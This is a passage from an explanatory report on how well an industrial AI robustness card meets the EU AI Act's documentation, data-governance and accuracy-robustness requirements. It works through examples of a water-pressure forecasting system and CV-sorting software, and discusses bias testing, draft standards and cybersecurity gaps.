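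It is harder to know how much detail is enough. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a detailed guide that goes through Annex IV item by item, though it isn't binding and predates the Omnibus. The guide recommends a separate sheet for each dataset, with the real meaning of every column, how the file marks missing values, and a comparison of the data before and after processing. The IARC protocol already produces most of that comparison.

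The guide also tells providers to explain why they deleted any outliers and to include a sample of the deleted data. This could matter a great deal to the water company because pressure readings from a burst main look like errors. A cleaning script that discards extreme values could remove the events the model should learn to predict. If the card had only a single line about outlier removal, readers would probably miss the problem. The company would do better to attach a full datasheet and use the card as a summary.

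Item 2(d) covers only the description of the data, so a description can be complete even if the data is bad. Article 10 sets the requirements for the data itself.

### Test results and signed reports

The IARC only partly fills item 2(g), even though it is meant for testing. The card covers the test procedures, test data, metrics and robustness results. But the item also requires "test logs and all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", and none of the card's five fields requires a signature.

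AESIA's minimum for each test record is the date, the data version, the AI system version, the results and the signature. An IARC card has the date, the results and an identifier for the data, but it has the version of the model instead of the system.

The word "all" also matters. Suppose the water company's first model had only 60% coverage at a sensor offset of 1%, and the engineers kept retraining it until coverage reached 86%. The card would show 86%, but the technical documentation should also contain the reports on the failed attempts. Without them, an inspector couldn't tell whether the engineers had improved the model or had tried so many versions that one passed by luck.

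Closing this gap would take fairly little work. Under the IARC protocol, the developer already stores the code version and data identifiers with the results. The company would also need to archive the full output of every test run, have a named engineer sign each report, and put the report's reference number on the card. If a notified body is involved, the company has a practical reason to do this. Under Annex VII, in Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the amended Act, the notified body can demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it.

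The Spanish guide also covers more kinds of testing than the IARC. It includes ordinary software tests, such as tests of individual components, of how the components work together, and of the interface. Item 2(g) also covers potentially discriminatory impacts. The IARC's stress tests on the forecasting model cover neither.

### Capabilities and limits

The card helps with two of the subjects in point 3. It gives the model's accuracy and known weaknesses, and its operating range is a useful start on the specification of input data. AESIA also wants that specification to include how often data should arrive, which checks lead the system to reject a reading, and how the system records rejected readings.

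The provider must also state the system's accuracy for each group of people that deployers will use it on. For the CV-sorting software, this would be one of the most important parts of the file. The original model card has a section for results by group, so it would suit the software's provider better than the IARC, which has no such section because industrial sensor data is mostly about machines.

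It would be sensible for the water company to break its results down by district, even though it could reasonably say that it uses its system on pipes rather than people. A neighbourhood with few sensors might get worse forecasts, and point 3 also requires the provider to document foreseeable sources of discrimination.

The card is weakest on what happens to people when the model is wrong. Its limitations field might list the model's tendency to overestimate pressure on summer evenings, but point 3 also requires the provider to describe the foreseeable unintended outcomes. A false warning of high pressure could lead an operator to slow the pumps, which could lower the real pressure enough for dirty groundwater to enter through leaks. To describe such outcomes, the company needs to know how operators respond to warnings, which it can't learn from a test on archived data.

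### Why the metrics suit the system

Point 4 requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics". The IARC's designers call for metrics that fit the task, but the card has no field for explaining the choice. The original model card has a section for these reasons, which a developer could borrow and add a paragraph to.

That paragraph would be hard to write honestly for the water company's main metric. The card reports a mean forecast error of 0.04 bar on normal data. Suppose that figure comes from 10,000 forecasts, of which only 20 fall in periods of dangerous pressure. If the model were wrong by a full 1 bar in all 20, and by 0.038 bar in the other 9,980, the mean error would be:

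(20 × 1 + 9,980 × 0.038) / 10,000 ≈ 0.04 bar

The model could therefore fail every time it was really needed and still get the same score. The average coverage of its intervals would barely change, because 20 misses in 10,000 forecasts are only 0.2%.

Article 3 of the Act defines the performance of an AI system as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. The water system's purpose is to warn the control room in time, so the company needs to report how many dangerous episodes the system missed, how many false alarms it gave and how much notice operators had. Forecast error is a reasonable metric for the engineers improving the model, but a poor one to put first in the technical documentation.

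### Past and planned changes

The IARC can partly fill point 6, the description of relevant changes, although its designers list this item as missing. The card has a date and a version, and its radar plot can compare the current model with earlier ones, so a company that kept every card would have a decent history of the model. The company would still have to add the reason for each change and describe changes to the rest of the system, such as a new alarm screen.

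Item 2(f) concerns changes the provider plans in advance, and the card has no place for these. Suppose the water company intends to retrain the model every spring. It can describe this plan in its initial conformity assessment, along with the tests each new version must pass. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the company leaves the plan out, it will have to determine each spring whether the retrained model counts as substantially modified.

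### Why a card about a model can't describe a system

Most of the items that the card doesn't fill concern the system around the model. The water company's system works in seven steps, and the model performs only one of them:

1. Sensors measure the pressure in the pipes.
2. A radio network sends the readings to a server.
3. Software converts the units and fills short gaps.
4. The model produces a forecast and a 90% interval.
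5. An alarm rule compares the forecast with the safe limits.
6. A screen in the control room displays the warning.
7. An operator decides what to do.

The IARC tests cover the fourth step and some faults in the first. Suppose the model forecasts pressure 30 minutes ahead and operators need 20 minutes to respond. The radio network sends its readings in batches to save battery power, so they can arrive up to 15 minutes late, which could leave operators only 15 minutes to respond. The engineers' archived test data doesn't show this delay because each reading carries the time at which the sensor took it. Every figure on the card would therefore be correct even though the system could warn operators too late.

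Someone completing item 1(b) would have a good chance of finding this problem. AESIA recommends documenting the type of connection, the format of the data and a unique identifier for each sensor under that item, and the network's speed and delays under 1(e). A problem with one of these details can stop the system from working.

Human oversight has the same difficulty. In the stress tests, only 52% of outcomes fell inside the model's 90% intervals at a sensor offset of 3%. Item 2(e) requires the provider to assess what operators need to interpret such output. They may need a warning that a sensor has drifted, or training not to trust the software too much. A card can report the 52%, but the provider has to watch operators using the screen to find out whether they would notice anything wrong.

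Other kinds of technical document can fill some of these gaps. For the system architecture in item 2(c), the Spanish guide suggests C4, a method of drawing software in increasing detail. But *RAD-AI* (2026), a study of architecture documentation, gave standard C4 diagrams an average of only 5.2 out of 20 for their coverage of Annex IV, with nothing on data governance, risk management or human oversight. A company that combined a robustness card with C4 diagrams would document its data and architecture well, but would still need separate documentation of risk management and human oversight.

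*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) deals with the difference between models and systems by using separate documents for data, models and applications. The application document refers to the model document, which refers to the data document. Each team can then write about the part it knows, and several applications that use the same model can refer to one model document. A robustness card seems to belong in such a set as the model document.

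### Instructions for use

The instructions for use in item 1(h) are for the deployer, in this case the city's water utility. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists twelve things they must contain, some only where relevant. The card has good material for four: the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and robustness, and the specifications for input data. It has little or nothing for most of the others, which include human oversight, planned changes, the system's expected lifetime, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

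The two documents also have different readers. Instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. Most people in a control room won't understand a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 0.3. AESIA points out that the deployer is an organisation, so everyone from the manager who installs the system to the night-shift operator must be able to use the instructions.

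Some of the card's results can be used to write the instructions for use, but only with extra information. The model passed its tests at a sensor offset of 1% and failed at 2%. Article 13 requires the instructions to include necessary maintenance and how often to do it, so the water utility needs to know when to recalibrate its sensors. That depends on how fast they drift, which isn't on the card. If the manufacturer states a drift of up to 0.1% a month, a sensor could reach 1% after ten months. Since the model had almost no margin left at 1%, the instructions should probably call for recalibration every six months.

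### Does the IARC cover "most" of the information?

Windmann and colleagues write that their focus on the model lets them cover "most of the information" in Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV. In their discussion of limitations, they list items 1(d) to 1(h) and points 5 to 8 of the annex as missing, which is nine of its 23 items. "Most" would be correct for Annex IV if the card covered the other 14.

The card can fill nine items of the required technical documentation, fewer than the 14 the paper counts. The paper itself states that the card omits human–machine interaction and security or covers them only indirectly, so 2(e) and 2(h) should count as missing. That leaves 12 items, barely more than half. The card also has no field for interaction with other hardware and software (1(b)), the system architecture (2(c)), planned changes (2(f)) or the monitoring system (point 9), which reduces the count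 to eight. Adding point 6, which the card can fill but the paper leaves out of its count, brings the total to nine.

The card doesn't fill point 9, which requires a detailed description of the arrangements for evaluating the system once customers are using it. It doesn't cover who collects the data, how often they review it or what they do about a bad result. Windmann and colleagues present the card as a tool for monitoring as well as testing, and its operating range and stress-test results would be useful in a monitoring plan.

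The claim about Articles 9 to 15 has a similar problem. The card's fields refer to parts of Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 15, but not to Article 12 on logging or Article 14 on human oversight.

Counting items is a crude method, since a photograph counts as much as a whole programme of tests. Weighting the items by technical content only partly supports "most", because the card covers 2(d) and 2(g) but doesn't fill the risk management system or the monitoring plan, which are also large subjects. A fair description would be that the IARC covers "much of the technical evidence about the model", which is still a good reason to use it.

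Several of the references to the Act also need correcting:

| Card field | Reference in the IARC paper | Better reference |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Articles 11 and 13(3), Annex IV | Annex IV, 1(a) |
| Intended use | Article 13 | Article 13(3)(b)(i) and Annex IV, 1(a) |
| Data | Articles 10(2) to (4) and 11, Annex IV, 2(a) | Annex IV, 2(d), with Article 10 |
| Evaluation | Articles 9(6) to (8), 13(3)(b) and 15(1) to (4) | The same articles, plus Annex IV, 2(g), 3 and 4 |
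| Limitations | Article "13 (b)", Annex IX | Article 13(3)(b) and Annex IV, 3 |

Item 2(d) covers data, so a provider that followed the paper's reference to 2(a) could put its dataset description in the wrong part of the file. The reference is understandable because AESIA recommends also including a summary of the data under 2(a), which concerns the methods and steps of development.

Annex IX is the wrong annex. It lists the information that providers must register when they test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, and does not cover a model's known limitations. The reference may be a typing error for Annex IV.

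The evaluation field has no reference to Annex IV, even though testing, performance limits and metrics are among the card's best contributions to the technical documentation. The paper therefore understates the card's usefulness here.

### Do model cards "greatly overlap" with the file?

The appliedAI Institute's *Model cards*, a guidance page for engineers, states that the information in a model card "greatly overlaps" with the technical documentation and the instructions for use. This seems hard to reconcile with a card that fills one of the 23 items in the technical documentation.

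Nearly everything on a model card is useful somewhere in the technical documentation, but most of the items in the documentation have no counterpart on the card. This is consistent with the institute's description of cards as well suited to "provide or supplement" the required information.

The institute also has in mind a broader card than the IARC, one that usually includes sections on the model's architecture, the computing infrastructure, and the training procedure and parameters. Those sections would partly fill item 2(c) and cover 2(a) and 2(b) better. The water company could add them to its robustness card in an afternoon, but it would still need to describe the radio network, the alarm screen and the operators. The team that trained the model may never have seen any of these.

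## Which data-governance duties can the card show have been met?

Article 10 of the Act applies to training, validation and testing data. In Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the amended text, paragraph 2 lists eight matters that the provider's data practices must cover, paragraph 3 sets quality requirements for the data, and paragraph 4 requires the data to suit the setting where customers will use the system.

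The table compares these duties with what the water company's robustness card would contain if its engineers followed the IARC protocol.

| Article | What the duty concerns | What the card supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | Design choices | How the engineers split the data and set the operating range | Reasons for the choices |
| 10(2)(b) | Collection and origin, and the original purpose of collecting any personal data | Source of the data and identifiers for each version | Original purpose |
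| 10(2)(c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Processing steps, with missing values before and after | Labelling, and reasons for deletions |
| 10(2)(d) | Assumptions about what the data measures | No specific field | The assumptions |
| 10(2)(e) | Whether enough suitable data is available | Dataset overview and coverage of the operating range | A judgement on whether it is enough |
| 10(2)(f) | Examination for biases that could harm people | No field | The examination |
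| 10(2)(g) | Measures against those biases | No field | The measures |
| 10(2)(h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Uncovered conditions and known limitations | A plan for closing the gaps |
| 10(3) | Relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness | Distributions, missing values and drift | Whether the data represents the people affected |
| 10(4) | The specific setting of use | Site characteristics and operating modes | A check for each new setting |

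### Origin, preparation and assumptions

The card is good at tracing data to its source, but it has no place to record why personal data was originally collected, which point (b) also requires. Pressure readings are not personal data, but the requirement would apply if the company improved its forecasts with readings from household water meters, which can reveal when people are at home. The utility collected those readings for billing. The provider would have to account for that original purpose, and data protection law might not allow the new one.

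For point (c), the comparison of missing values before and after processing is useful evidence that somebody checked what the cleaning did, but it doesn't establish that the cleaning was correct.

The assumptions covered by point (d) are easy to overlook because they are rarely visible in the data. Water pressure falls by roughly 0.1 bar for every metre of height, so if a sensor at a pumping station reads 4 bar, the pressure in a street 20 metres uphill is only about 2 bar. A company that assumes the sensor represents the whole district could forecast the sensor's readings perfectly and still miss dangerously low pressure uphill. None of the card's stress tests would reveal this, because the test data comes from the same sensor.

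The firm that sells CV-sorting software makes a similar assumption if it trains its model on past hiring decisions. The data records whom recruiters chose, which may be quite different from who would have done the job well.

### Gaps and representativeness

The card does better on gaps, because its plots show which parts of the operating range the training data covers. But data that covers the full range of values can still miss some situations. Suppose the water company has two years of readings with only three burst mains. Those bursts might produce every pressure from normal down to zero, so the plot would show no gap, even if all three happened in the same type of pipe. An engineer who knows the network would have to notice that the other pipe types are missing. Point (h) also requires the provider to work out how to address a gap that prevents compliance, for example by simulating more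 bursts or buying data from another city.

Article 10(3) requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". That allowance doesn't extend to relevance and representativeness, although data need only be "sufficiently" representative, which leaves some room. The card's drift check helps show whether the data are still representative. If the pressure pattern changed when a new pumping station opened last year, the older readings may no longer represent the network. A provider may also meet the standard with several datasets together, so a summer dataset and a winter dataset could each be incomplete.

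The card may be most useful for Article 10(4). The IARC's operating range should include the characteristics of the site and its equipment. If the company trained its model in a flat coastal city and wants to sell it in a hilly one, it can collect readings from the hilly city and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them and the training data. A large distance would be a good reason to retrain the model before selling it. A card from the first city is no evidence about the second, so the company has to repeat the comparison for each new city.

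### Bias that harms people

Under points (f) and (g), the provider must examine its data for biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The IARC's data field cites the whole of Article 10(2), but neither the field nor the protocol behind it includes an examination for bias.

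These duties matter for industrial systems too. Point (f) especially covers cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Whenever the water system warns of high pressure, operators slow the pumps and the pressure drops. If the company later retrains the model on those records, they will contain warning signs followed by normal pressure, and the model may learn that the signs are harmless. That bias could endanger people without discriminating against anyone. The card's drift check might show that dangerous readings had become rarer, which the engineers could easily take as good news.

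Discrimination is the more obvious worry with the CV-sorting software. To use invented figures, suppose the firm tests its software on 5,000 applications that a panel of experienced recruiters has also assessed, and counts every wrong recommendation. One hundred of the applicants have a long-term illness, and their CVs often contain career gaps.

| Applicants | Number | Wrong recommendations | Error rate |
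|---|---|---|---|
| With a long-term illness | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 245 | 5% |
| All | 5,000 | 265 | 5.3% |

The overall rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their size:

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3%

If the software had worked equally well for both groups, the overall error rate would have been 5%. Few people would investigate a difference of 0.3 percentage points. If the firm had limited the overall error rate to 6%, the software would have stayed within that limit until the error rate for ill applicants went above 55%.

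Distance measures wouldn't help much either. If the training data contained no ill applicants but otherwise matched the real applicants perfectly, the firm could compare the length of career gaps in the two sets and find almost no difference. Ill applicants are only 2% of the real group, so leaving them out can change the share of applicants below any given length by at most two percentage points. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which runs from 0 to 1, can't exceed 0.02, and a sensor engineer would call that an excellent match. Even a large distance would only show that the data differs, and the firm would still have to find out whom the software wrongly rejects.

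The firm needs results for each group, and enough people in each group to make the results meaningful. With 20 errors among 100 ill applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 13% to 29%, well above everyone else's 5%. A test on 500 applications would have included only about ten ill applicants. Two errors among those ten would also be a 20% error rate, but the interval would run from about 3% to 56%, so the firm couldn't rule out that the software had the same error rate for both groups.

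### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To calculate these rates, the firm must know which applicants are ill. Health data is one of the "special categories" of personal data, which also include data on ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. EU data protection law forbids companies from processing such data unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not special categories, so a firm has to follow only the ordinary data protection rules when it compares men with women.

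The Digital Omnibus deleted Article 10(5), the AI Act's exception for bias testing, and moved its conditions almost word for word to Article 4a(1). Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). They must meet six conditions in addition to the usual data protection rules. Only conditions (c) and (f) explicitly mention records, but without records a provider would struggle to prove that it had met the others.

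| Condition in Article 4a(1) | Records |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | Results of any attempt with other data |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Description of the measures |
| (c) Strict controls, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access | **Required:** documentation of access |
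| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | Storage and sharing settings |
| (e) Deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first | Retention date and proof of deletion |
| (f) An explanation in the provider's data protection records | **Required:** why the processing was strictly necessary, and why other data would not do |

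Condition (a) could well stop the CV-sorting firm from using health data. The firm could take ordinary CVs, insert an 18-month career gap and see whether the software's recommendations change. If this reveals the problem, the firm doesn't need to know who is ill. If illness affects CVs in subtler ways, such as more part-time work and more frequent job changes, this test might miss the problem. The firm would then have a much better case for using real data, and could support it with the test report.

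Condition (e) conflicts with the IARC's emphasis on reproducible results, because nobody can rerun a test on deleted data. The firm should therefore keep the signed report and the results for each group after it deletes the health data. If it retrains the model a year later, it may need to collect new data and justify doing so again. A card could give the group results and refer to these records, but an access log would not belong in it.

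Article 4a is a permission and doesn't oblige anyone to collect sensitive data. For providers of high-risk systems, the duty to look for bias comes from Article 10. Article 4a(2) extends the permission, under the same conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases likely to cause the harms listed in Article 10(2)(f), but Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty for them to do so.

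An employer that uses the CV-sorting software can therefore rely on Article 4a to test it on its own applicants. The old exception covered only the provider. According to the recitals, deployers can also cause bias, and biased tools for assessing applications for public permits can shut some groups out of services. The permission already applies, well before the high-risk duties begin, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to prepare for them.

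The IARC paper by Windmann and colleagues misleadingly lists "data governance for personal data (Art. 10 (5-6))" among the subjects the card leaves out. Even before the Omnibus, paragraph 5 covered only special categories of personal data, and only for work on bias. Paragraph 6 is about AI systems that developers build without training a model, not about personal data. For these systems, such as one that applies rules written by experts, Article 10's requirements apply only to the testing data.

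Because of this mistake, a manufacturer with no personal data might conclude from the paper that the card covers everything it needs under Article 10, and never examine its data for biases that affect safety.

### Reporting on data and looking after it

Article 10(2) requires "data governance and management practices", which people have to keep carrying out. Suppose the water utility replaces some sensors that measure pressure relative to the surrounding air with ones that measure it relative to a vacuum, so the new readings are about 1 bar higher. With good data governance, the utility tells the provider about the change, an engineer corrects the readings, and someone approves the new dataset before anyone retrains the model.

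The card's drift plot would probably show the jump, but somebody has to look at the plot, find the cause and have the authority to stop the retraining. A series of cards can provide indirect evidence that this happens. For example, if the March card shows a jump and the April card lists a corrected dataset, someone evidently acted. The provider would still need a change record to show who approved the correction and why.

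A full dataset datasheet would cover more of this work. The data template in *TechOps*, by Lucaj and colleagues, has fields for the dataset's maintenance status, how often it changes, how people labelled it and how the company checked the labels. It also covers licences, access, retention, deletion and security measures such as encryption and audit logs. The access and deletion sections would be particularly useful to a provider relying on Article 4a, and the IARC has no equivalent.

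Lucaj and colleagues tested the template on a dataset from an online clothing shop that wanted to recommend sizes from customers' photographs. The shop had people label the skin tones in the photographs so it could check whether its system worked equally well for everyone. The completed datasheet shows that most of the customers had light skin and that the labelling may be biased. A developer who reads it learns that the system might work worse for people with darker skin, and that the dataset contains relatively few examples for testing this.

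Under Article 10(3), data must be good enough for the system's intended purpose, which even a very thorough datasheet can't establish. Lucaj and colleagues designed their template so that a dataset's owner can complete it without knowing every system that will use the data. This is sensible because companies often reuse datasets, but the provider still has to explain why the data suits its own system. The shop's photographs might be adequate for recommending shirt sizes but inadequate for a medical device that examines skin.

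### The draft standards on datasets and bias

Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure whether data is "sufficiently representative", or how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. *Standardised bias?* points out that such details are largely up to the standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible, are preparing one standard on datasets and another on bias, and neither is finished.

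The bias standard, prEN 18283, is further along. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in data and bias that results from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A provider shouldn't rely on its own specification alone, because Article 10 also protects people the specification leaves out.

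As of August 2026, DIN listed the planned European datasets standard as prEN 18284, with no published draft. The standard is meant to include metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which closely match the qualities in Article 10(3). A provider could eventually use those metrics in the data field of a robustness card.

James Davenport's June 2025 outline of the contents, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, lists chapters on governance, raw data, labelling, release, maintenance and the independence of test data. Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for both standards, also asked how anyone could standardise the phrase "strictly necessary", and said help would be welcome. The phrase is now in Article 4a, so providers who want to use sensitive data still have to judge for themselves what it means.

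Both standards are being developed faster than usual, according to the law firm CMS. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft can skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry result is positive. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, so the first published version of the bias standard could be very close to the current draft, including any faults raised during the enquiry. CMS reports that critics think the shortened process weakens consensus.

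According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publishing a standard won't immediately give providers a presumption of conformity, because the Commission first checks whether the standard accurately reflects the Act. The quality management standard, EN 18286, is ahead of the other two. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first European standard written for the Act's high-risk rules, but it doesn't replace the detailed standards on data and bias.

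Until those are ready, providers can consult CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), a technical report that maps existing standards and regulations on managing data and checking its quality. Following it, however, gives no presumption of conformity.

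## Does the card show that a system is accurate and robust enough?

A robustness card should be most useful for Article 15, which sets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus didn't change this article. The table compares these requirements with what the water company's card would contain.

| Demand in Article 15 | What the card supplies | What is missing |
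|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy (paragraph 1), stated in the instructions for use (paragraph 3) | Forecast error and interval coverage | Reasons why these levels are good enough |
| Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle (paragraph 1) | Drift checks and results for earlier versions | Results from the system in use |
| Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies (paragraph 4) | Stress tests of the model | Faults elsewhere in the system, and organisational measures |
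| Redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness (paragraph 4) | No field | The plans |
| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning (paragraph 4) | Drift checks, which may reveal a loop | Measures against the loop |
| Resilience to attacks (paragraph 5) | No field | A security assessment, measures and tests |

### Robust models and robust systems

Article 15(4) mentions redundancy only as one option, so not every system needs a backup, but the provider must still take some technical and organisational measures. The water company could add a simple alarm that sounds whenever the measured pressure leaves the safe limits. The alarm wouldn't warn operators in advance, but it would work even if the model failed.

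Redundancy can make a system more robust than its model. The water model fails its test at a sensor offset of 2%, but a system with two sensors at each point could detect a difference between their readings and warn the operator, unless both sensors drift in the same direction. The card would include the model's failure but not this protection.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. The water system works in seven steps, from the sensors to the operator. If each step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would work only about 93% of the time (0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93). But failures are often connected. One storm can cut both the power and the radio network, for example, so the provider can't just multiply the figures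 from separate tests.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Article 15 sets no threshold for accuracy or robustness, so the provider first decides what is enough, taking into account the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, as Article 8 requires. A notified body or a national authority can then disagree, and a court may have to settle the matter. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make these judgements less subjective.

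The wording makes the provider's decision harder. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues conclude that, for robustness, "appropriate" means as resilient as possible. Taken literally, this would require a provider to keep improving its system indefinitely. The researchers soften this reading by noting that the Act also lets providers balance its requirements against each other and accept some residual risk.

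On this reading, the water company must do more than meet its own limits. An authority could ask why the company didn't specify more accurate sensors, given that the model barely passed at an offset of 1%. The company would need a record of the improvements it considered and why it rejected them, and the card has no field for either.

For accuracy, a more concrete test comes from an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, whose members Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes comparing a system with the commonly available alternatives for the same task:

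- The minimum is the average accuracy of people doing the task.
- If a non-AI system in common use is more accurate than people, its accuracy becomes the minimum.
- Other AI systems count too, once they have reached a certain accuracy over a reasonable period and that accuracy is not exceptional.

A system that met this test could receive a presumption of conformity. One that failed could still go on sale if the provider proved that its benefits to society outweighed the risks of its lower accuracy. Where there is no accepted way to measure accuracy, Schnurr suggests deciding case by case whether the system is accurate enough not to put its users at risk.

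This is only a proposal, but it would give providers a target. The water company could run the utility's old forecasting method through the same stress tests and report both sets of results on the card. The old method would add only one line to the IARC's radar plot.

An average error rate is a weak test of the CV-sorting software. Suppose individual recruiters disagree with the expert panel on 7% of applications, whether or not the applicant is ill. The software's overall error rate of 5.3% is lower, but its 20% error rate for applicants with a long-term illness is nearly three times the recruiters' rate. A comparison with recruiters would therefore have to cover each group separately.

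### Accidents, attacks and unclear terms

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness in Article 15 concerns unintended problems, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. For example, a sensor that reads 2% too high is a robustness problem if the sensor is worn and a cybersecurity problem if somebody has tampered with it.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both natural faults and deliberate manipulation. They call the second kind "adversarial robustness", and the Act mostly treats it as cybersecurity. The IARC's focus on natural faults therefore matches the legal meaning of robustness quite well.

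Robustness and cybersecurity overlap. Recital 27 of the AI Act includes resistance to attacks under "technical robustness", and the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Engineers often can't tell at first why a sensor is wrong, so it would be sensible to plan for accidents and attacks together.

Several other terms in Article 15 lack a clear meaning:

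- **Accuracy.** The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and this choice can change how robust a model looks. At a sensor offset of 1%, the water model's mean error rises by half, but its interval coverage falls by only four percentage points. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", by which they mean picking a flattering metric. The IARC makes this harder because the developer recalculates every measure in every scenario.
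- **Consistently.** Researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a metric over time, but nobody has said how much variance is too much. Variance also ignores order. Monthly errors of 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 bar have the same variance as 0.04, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.06, although only the first model is getting steadily worse. A provider should plot the results as well.
- **Lifecycle.** This could mean the period in which customers use the system, or everything from design to retirement. Article 12 uses "lifetime", which may or may not be the same.
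- **Model flaws.** The Act lists these among the weaknesses that attackers can exploit. The term could cover only programming mistakes, or also properties of a model that works as designed.

### Feedback loops

The Act's specific rule on feedback loops applies to systems that "continue to learn". Nolte and colleagues interpret this as online learning, in which a model keeps updating itself as new data arrives. Under that interpretation, the rule doesn't cover the water company's model, because engineers retrain it every spring and it doesn't update itself.

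Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, takes a broader view in its robustness guide, *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025). The guide includes systems that learn through scheduled data collection and progressive updates, which would cover the spring retraining. It isn't binding, but the company has good reason to follow it here, because operators' responses to warnings will affect the next version's training data however the law classifies the retraining. Nolte and colleagues also think that feedback loops in models that don't update themselves may need attention under the general duty in Article 15(1), because such loops can reduce accuracy.

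The company could mark every period in which operators acted on a warning, then leave that period's readings out of training or treat them separately. The card has no field for this measure, although its limitations field could mention the problem.

### What the Spanish guide asks for

AESIA's guide goes well beyond stress tests. Its main additions are these:

| What AESIA covers | What the IARC card has |
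|---|---|
| Stability and sensitivity: limits on how much the output may change when the inputs change slightly | Error and coverage at rising fault severity, but no limits on changes in the output |
| Relevance: how much each input affects the output, and whether the right inputs matter | No field |
| Reachability: whether a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings reaches its goals and avoids failure states | No field |
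| Detecting use outside the intended domain | An operating range, but no required response |
| Stopping safely when the system can't work reliably | No field |
| Redundancy and backup plans | No field |
| Plans against the decline of systems that keep learning | Drift checks only |

The first of these is closest to the card's own tests. AESIA's example is a system that identifies false complaints. Its most serious mistake would be to classify a true complaint as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The developer takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words, and checks whether the system responds uniformly. A similar test for the water model would change each set of readings slightly and look for sudden jumps in the forecast, which an average error could hide. The guide warns that such a test covers only the examples tested and others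 very similar to them, so the developer needs many examples.

Relevance matters because a model can do well in a robustness test by ignoring an input it needs. Suppose the water model has learned the usual daily pattern of demand and mostly ignores the pressure sensor. A faulty sensor would barely affect its forecasts, so the model would do very well in the IARC's offset test, but it would also fail to detect a burst main. A developer who checked which inputs drive the forecast would find this quickly.

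If the warning software simply switched itself off when readings left the operating range, operators could take the silence to mean that everything was fine. For a safe stop, the screen would have to show clearly that the forecasts had stopped, and the operators would need another way to monitor the pressure.

### Deliberate attacks

Cybersecurity is the card's biggest gap under Article 15. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against manipulated training data, compromised pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attempts to extract confidential information, and model flaws. The IARC covers none of these, because Windmann and colleagues chose to focus on natural faults.

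That choice makes sense for a research tool, but a provider of a high-risk system can't rely on it. The rate of past attacks in factories is a poor guide to the risk for a city's water supply, which someone might have a reason to target.

Ordinary stress tests can't fill the gap either. If a model fails badly on one input in a million, a random fault will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker can search for that input and needs to find it only once.

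The Act does not expect perfect protection. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. The provider still needs evidence that its system meets this slightly lower standard, and the water company's card would contain none.

A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, shows what this evidence might look like. The provider would identify the system's vulnerabilities, the threats and the resulting risks, choose measures, test them against acceptance criteria, and document each step. Because some techniques won't be available for every kind of system, the draft allows alternatives if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. It does not guarantee protection against all attacks, and it leaves the conventional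 security of servers and networks to other standards.

The card could cite the resulting security report by number but shouldn't reproduce it. Customers and suppliers may share the card, and details of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker.

### Complying through the Cyber Resilience Act

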